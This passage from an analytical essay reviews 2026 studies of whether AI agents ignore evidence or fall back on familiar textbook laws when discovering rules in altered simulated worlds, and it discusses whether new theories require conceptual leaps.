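Claude revised its hypotheses most often and also ignored evidence most often, presumably because it gathered more evidence. The 26% also depends on how often agents had reason to revise, so it is not the share of refutations that led to a revision. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct may never see it refuted, and some tasks involved carrying out a known procedure, which may require no hypothesis.

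Claude Sonnet 4.5 also annotated the runs, including its own. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of its labels in a sample of 25 records. But a result counts as ignored when the annotator finds no link from it to a later step, and the annotator had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of. This may have inflated the 68% figure. All three models are more than a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

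Ríos-García and colleagues found that the model affected performance far more than the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They concluded that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' reasoning. But they tested only two simple scaffolds, neither of which required an agent to keep track of its hypotheses.

### Making agents record their hypotheses

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, built a system that does require this. Its agent maintains several competing structural causal models, each specifying which variables affect which others and giving an equation for every effect. The agent chooses experiments for which the models' predictions differ, and records those predictions beforehand. It then revises any model whose prediction was wrong and discards revisions that contradict earlier results. Each revision must be the smallest that accounts for the evidence,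 so the system imposes a form of parsimony instead of leaving it to the language model.

One set of tests involved working out which genes regulate which others in 45 simulated networks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, EvoSCM recovered the whole network in 77.0% of cases, compared with 18.5% for the basic agent and 34.1% for the best of four other methods of learning from experience. With the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, EvoSCM raised the share from 28.2% to 70.4%.

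Writing hypotheses down was not enough by itself. In simulated physical worlds, GPT-5.5's explanations scored 75.1% with the full system and 51.6% with the basic agent. The full system's score fell to 48.2% when the researchers replaced the causal models with hypotheses in ordinary prose, and to 47.5% when the agent chose experiments at random. The gains therefore seem to depend on hypotheses precise enough to yield testable predictions, and on experiments that can distinguish between them. Zhao and colleagues tested EvoSCM only in simulations, where data are cleaner and experiments cheaper than in a laboratory.

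Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) describe the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. An AI agent following the protocol writes its hypotheses in prose but attaches a probability to each, which it can change only by citing evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8 and refuted once it falls to 0.2. The researchers used the protocol with GPT-5.5 to study why a computer model of atomic forces favours particular crystal structures. In one run, the agent gave a plausible textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing the mechanism.

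In three runs without the protocol, an agent that planned its work in the usual way spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The difference between the agents is partly built into the design, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs, and each change made with that tool counted as an update. The researchers compared how the agents worked, not how accurate their conclusions were. They showed that the protocol lets a reader trace which evidence changed each belief.

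The agent still chooses its own probabilities and decides whether its evidence is trustworthy. No hypothesis that began with a probability above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that warranted them, or it may not have tested the ones it favoured severely enough. Reversed data could distinguish between these possibilities, because researchers would know in advance which of the agent's confident hypotheses the evidence contradicts.

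## Physical laws that contradict the textbook

An agent that finds a rod-cell gene active in cone cells can reasonably suspect a labelling error. It has less reason to distrust the data in several tests with invented physics, because its instructions include a warning that the laws of nature may have changed. The law that best fits the observations in these tests is rare or absent in training text, so a model that relies on common claims can be expected to give the textbook law instead.

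### Rules from everyday descriptions

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave three models ten or twelve plain descriptions of events in each of three worlds. In one world, for example, a block moves at a steady pace while someone pulls it and stops as soon as the pulling stops. The models were not shown the underlying law and could not run experiments. They had to infer a set of rules, restate the rules so that someone else could apply them, predict new cases and review their own work. Each stage ran in a new session, and the prompt for the first stage banned words such as "acceleration" and "energy".

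Each model made five attempts per world. To pass, it had to get the first three stages right and, in the first two worlds, write a compact and well-organised set of rules.

| World | Main rule | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force equals mass times velocity | A push sets a body's speed, not its acceleration | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | Substances move towards their natural place, and heavier bodies fall faster | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
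| Decay World | Every measured quantity shrinks by 1% per second | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

Many of the failures had little to do with textbook physics. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right physics every time and failed three attempts only because its rules were redundant or disorganised. Claude failed twice because it dropped or distorted a correct rule when restating it. Gemini, however, inferred the standard law in four of its five attempts.

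Zhang added a request to the prompt for the smallest set of rules that explained everything. Before that, GPT-5.5 had failed the test of organisation on every attempt in the first world. With the request, the pass rate for organisation doubled in that world and reached 15 out of 15 in the Aristotelian one. A similar request might have led Sun and Saparov's models to simpler explanations too.

The Aristotelian world is less useful for testing reversion, because all its observations are true of the real world. A cart stops after the pusher lets go, an iron ball lands before a dried pea, and smoke rises. Newtonian physics also explains these facts once it includes friction and air resistance, so a model that uses Newtonian ideas has departed from a theory that textbooks often mention but usually reject, without contradicting the evidence. Some of the marking was also strict. Claude failed one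 attempt for predicting that a feather would fall straight down in an airless chamber. The expected answer was that no such chamber could exist, though none of the observations mentioned one.

### Slipping back to the standard ratio

Three observations in Decay World include numbers. The swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, sealed water cools from 353 K to 319 K in 10 seconds, and a top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds. Each of these is a loss of 1% per second.

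The models never predicted the wrong direction of change, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions had the wrong ratio. Zhang attributes these errors to relations from standard physics, most often the assumption that energy is what decays. For a small swing, a pendulum's energy is proportional to the square of its angle. If a model takes 1% per second off the energy, a swing that starts at 10° therefore shrinks too slowly. After 30 seconds, the two calculations give:

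by the world's rule: 10° × 0.99³⁰ = 7.4°

if energy decays instead: 10° × √(0.99³⁰) = 8.6°

The same slip changes some answers and not others:

| Case | By the world's rule | If energy falls by 1% per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum released at 10°, after 30 seconds | 7.4° | 8.6° |
| Flywheel at 200 radians per second, after 100 seconds | 73 | 121 |
| Sealed tea at 400 K, after 60 seconds | 219 K | 219 K |

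The tea comes out right either way because its thermal energy is proportional to its temperature.

The observations rule out the energy version. If energy fell by 1% per second, the spring would still be swinging about 6 cm after 100 seconds. A 2% loss would fit the spring and the top but cool the water too fast. A theory based on energy therefore needs two rates, while the correct rule needs one. This brings Decay World close to the crossed test, and the models' errors typically favoured the familiar law.

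However, the rule is simple only for certain quantities. If a pendulum's angle falls by 1% per second, the square of the angle falls by about 2%, so the rule can't literally hold for "every measurable quantity". One of the four numerical questions was also about the radius of an orbit, for which the observations gave no figures. Four of the eight failures at the first stage came from models not inferring that one rate covered everything, while only one came from explicitly proposing a hidden quantity such as energy. Caution about generalising may therefore explain some of the errors.

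Asking the models to check their work did not help much. Across the three worlds, 30 attempts contained a mistake in the physics, and in 22 of them the model's review reported none.

### When the model chooses the experiments

Zhang's models were given their observations and didn't have to collect them, so poor experiments can't explain their errors. A model that has to collect its own data may give a textbook answer because it never made the measurement that would have contradicted it.

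*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws. Some contain invisible matter, and in one the force between particles periodically switches between attraction and repulsion. In each of up to 16 rounds, an agent places test particles and receives noisy measurements of their motion. It then submits an explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. The agent passes if the program's error is below 10% and a judging model scores the explanation at least nine out of ten on a rubric written by experts.

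Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds in a single attempt and half of them in at least one of five attempts. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 21.7% and 36.4%. None of the other nine models passed more than 9.1%, even with five attempts.

Two of Claude's runs in the world with the switching force show how much the experiments matter. In one run, it noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, measured over longer periods and found that the force changed with time. In the other, it looked at the motion over short times and guessed that the force was proportional to 1/r, where r is distance. It then measured over even shorter times, too short to detect the oscillation, and submitted the wrong law with most of its rounds unused. The model and the world were the same in both runs, so prior knowledge can't explain the difference.

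Wiemann and colleagues conclude that insufficient experimentation caused most failures. But GPT-5.5, one of the two best models, mostly failed because it did not consider the right kind of law. Claude, the other, failed for a wider range of reasons, including how it designed experiments and monitored its own progress. GPT-5.5 predicted motion more accurately than Claude, but its explanations did not improve significantly after four rounds. The researchers suggest that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers.

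A familiar but wrong law can also fit almost perfectly. In a world where attraction fades unusually slowly with distance, Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square law, like Newton's law of gravity. The proposed law's mean squared error on new particles was only 0.0005, yet the judge gave Qwen3.5's explanation five out of ten. To decide whether this was reversion, we would need to fit both laws to the measurements the agent had collected. If the true law fitted clearly better, the agent overlooked evidence. If both fitted equally well, the agent needed better experiments, and choosing the more familiar law until then was a reasonable use of a prior.

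In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), Rowstron and Chadha of ARIA, a British government research funder, tested GPT and Gemini models in five virtual worlds with about five hidden rules each. In the best of three runs, GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In a world of causal relationships, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Both models were presumably trained on much the same science, so familiarity with real laws is unlikely to explain the gap between their chemistry scores. The scores may overstate how well both models did, because the researchers did not subtract points for false rules.

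### Known formulas with new terms

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested which laws models had memorised by asking for the formulas before showing any data. Their benchmark contains 118 problems based on published research. Each of 14 models saw only a description of the variables and made five attempts at each formula. The researchers counted a formula as memorised by a model if at least three of the model's attempts matched the best published version. All 14 models had memorised the formula for 11 problems, and none had memorised it for 46.

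The researchers then built a simulator for each problem, with a hidden law that modified a published formula. For example, they added a term to a law of earthquake shaking for the way the ground absorbs the waves over distance. The models chose what to measure and tried to recover the law. These are average results across the models:

| What the model recovered | Problems whose formula every model had memorised | Problems whose formula no model had memorised |
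|---|---|---|
| At least the published form | 92% | 61% |
| The complete hidden law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

Memory helped models recover the familiar part of a law but apparently not the new part. GPT-6 did best, recovering the complete law in 42% of all problems and 39% of those that no model had memorised. One problem used a variant of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light. All 14 models recovered the published form, but none recovered the full law. They may have favoured the formula they knew or stopped measuring before the extra term became visible, either of which would lead to the same final answer.

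Huang and colleagues also gave the models real scientific data and asked for formulas that fitted better than the published ones. The models succeeded on 36% of the problems where none had memorised the formula, but only 12% of those where all had. Knowing a formula might make models less likely to search for a better one. But a formula may be famous because it fits so well that it is hard to improve. Disguising the variables in the same problem, as Zhang and Li did with gene names, would be a fairer test.

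Some models found a better formula than the one they submitted. The fit score runs from 0 to 1, with the best published formula at 0.5. On average, the best formula that GPT-5.4-mini tried scored 0.14 higher than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03 to 0.04. Weaker models may therefore go back to a poor formula even after writing down a good one.

### Noticing an anomaly without being asked

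In all these tests, the model knows it is supposed to find a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told 12 models only to explore a simulated room and report what they learned. The models had up to 100 turns to push and throw objects and build measuring devices. Fourteen rooms each had one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly, and a fifteenth followed ordinary physics.

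A report counted as a discovery if it gave the correct law and the model's recorded experiments supported every claim in it. GPT-6-Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 also identified the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, but the judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, found unsupported claims or reasoning in all its reports. GPT-6.1-Sol comes from the same company as GPT-6-Astra.

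In one room, a constant force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any movable object paused the force for ten units of time. GPT-6-Astra saw the ball start moving by itself, postponed the test it had planned and measured the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan. It never tried to explain the movement, so it can't have preferred a textbook explanation. Gemini also ended its runs after an average of 11 turns.

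Giving GPT-6-Astra an explicit task and a clue raised its discovery rate to 28.6%. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 did not help, because the model still stopped after about 40. The models were not always biased towards ordinary physics. In the room with no altered law, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports for claiming a new law or explaining ordinary events without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, decided that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it, although the ball was already moving before each push.

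### Whether a new theory needs a leap

The altered worlds contain observations that contradict the textbook. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had almost none when he began work on general relativity, his theory of gravity. Newton's theory already fitted nearly everything. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system that tried only to reduce prediction errors would have had little reason to replace Newton's theory, and might well have added the planet. This is a difficulty for one popular view, which treats scientific discovery as compression, the search for the shortest description of the data.

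Einstein couldn't deduce the new axioms either, because axioms are where deduction starts. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed a leap grounded in imagined physical experience, such as free fall, and that language models are structurally incapable of making one.

One objection is that general relativity did shorten the description of physics, by uniting gravity and inertia. Zahavy replies that this simplicity appeared only after years of complicated and mistaken equations, so a system looking for compression would have stopped before reaching it. This reply confuses how we judge theories with how we search for them, because a system can prefer the shortest final theory and still explore longer ones first.

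The data also contained more evidence than the prediction errors suggest. In Newton's theory, a body has an inertial mass, which resists pushes, and a gravitational mass, which gravity acts on. Experiments had shown that the two were equal to within about one part in a billion. Newton's theory allows any ratio between them, whereas a theory in which they are the same thing allows only a ratio of 1. If Newton's theory makes every ratio between 0 and 2 equally likely, it gives a ratio within a billionth of 1 a probability of one in a billion, so the evidence favours the second theory by a billion to one. This is MacKay's argument about the cubic formula, and it works even if Newton's predictions contain no errors.

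The calculation does not lead to general relativity by itself. A follower of Newton could add a law that inertial and gravitational mass are always equal, which would take only a few words and remove the advantage. Compression therefore gives a reason to look for a connection between gravity and inertia, but someone still has to think of curved spacetime.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes another reply to Zahavy, which is that imagining a fall was not the only route to Einstein's equations. Richard Feynman later reached them largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. But quantum field theory did not exist in 1907, and Feynman already knew the equations.

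Balani and Panda agree that discovery requires a leap, but deny that it requires physical experience. Their example is Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a constant. They argue that Planck had no dataset to compress, but they also write that measurements contradicted the classical prediction and that his formula reproduced the observed spectrum. A formula that fits a whole spectrum with one new constant looks like a good example of compression.

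Models can already make small leaps of this kind. In one of Yang and colleagues' rooms, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. GPT-6-Astra came up with two possible explanations: the balls were exchanging colours, or each was flipping between red and blue. It then collided two red balls, which stayed red, and so ruled out flipping. Unlike in the case of general relativity, however, both explanations used familiar concepts and the anomaly was easy to see.

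### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test. As Zhang describes it, researchers would give an AI system all the knowledge available before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system could not repeat a modern textbook because it would never have read one.

Passing the 1911 test would be a remarkable achievement, but it would not fully answer the argument about leaps, because the training data could include Einstein's idea that acceleration mimics gravity. He had the idea in 1907 and published it well before 1911. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest.

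An earlier cut-off makes the test stricter, because text from before 1900 contains neither special relativity nor Planck's formula. Hla has trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on such text, and Talkie, another model trained on old text, has 13 billion. If models this small failed to rediscover modern physics, we would learn very little about what theory change requires, because they could fail through lack of ability. Even Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on text that included modern physics, did not pass any of Wiemann and colleagues' worlds in five attempts.

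A success would be more interesting, but researchers would have to rule out leakage. Old books come in later editions with modern introductions and notes, and archives sometimes record the wrong date. If one in 10,000 documents in a collection of 100 million were misdated, 10,000 modern documents could get in. The people who write the questions also know the answer, and they can give part of it away by listing exactly the experiments that wave theory can't explain.

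The idea that light consists of particles would be weak evidence in any case, because Newton held it and many old books discuss it. A model would provide stronger evidence if it worked out that the energy of each particle is proportional to the frequency of the light, then used this to predict the result of an experiment it had not read about. Researchers would also need to report how many answers they collected, because one correct guess in a thousand attempts is much weaker evidence than the same correct answer every time.

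### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

In mathematics, an AI can reach a conclusion that no text contains, and others can check it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), Sophie Huiberts calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

The conjecture concerns the number of edges needed to travel between two corners of a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions. A cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and more than a million corners, but no two corners are more than 20 edges apart. The conjecture was that, for every polyhedron, the number of edges needed is at most some fixed power of the number of faces. The disproof shows that no such power exists.

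A model that only repeated claims from its training text could not have produced this result. The proof also passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so its acceptance didn't depend on how plausible the argument sounded or how many mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Zhang's models had no such reliable check when they reviewed their own physics.

The disproof is weaker evidence about conceptual leaps, because people had already stated the Hirsch conjecture precisely and decided what would count as a solution. The same is true of a similar case Zhang discusses from May 2026, when an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points. A physicist who proposes a new theory of gravity also has to choose the concepts and axioms. Lean can check whether a prediction follows from those axioms, but not whether the axioms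 describe the world.
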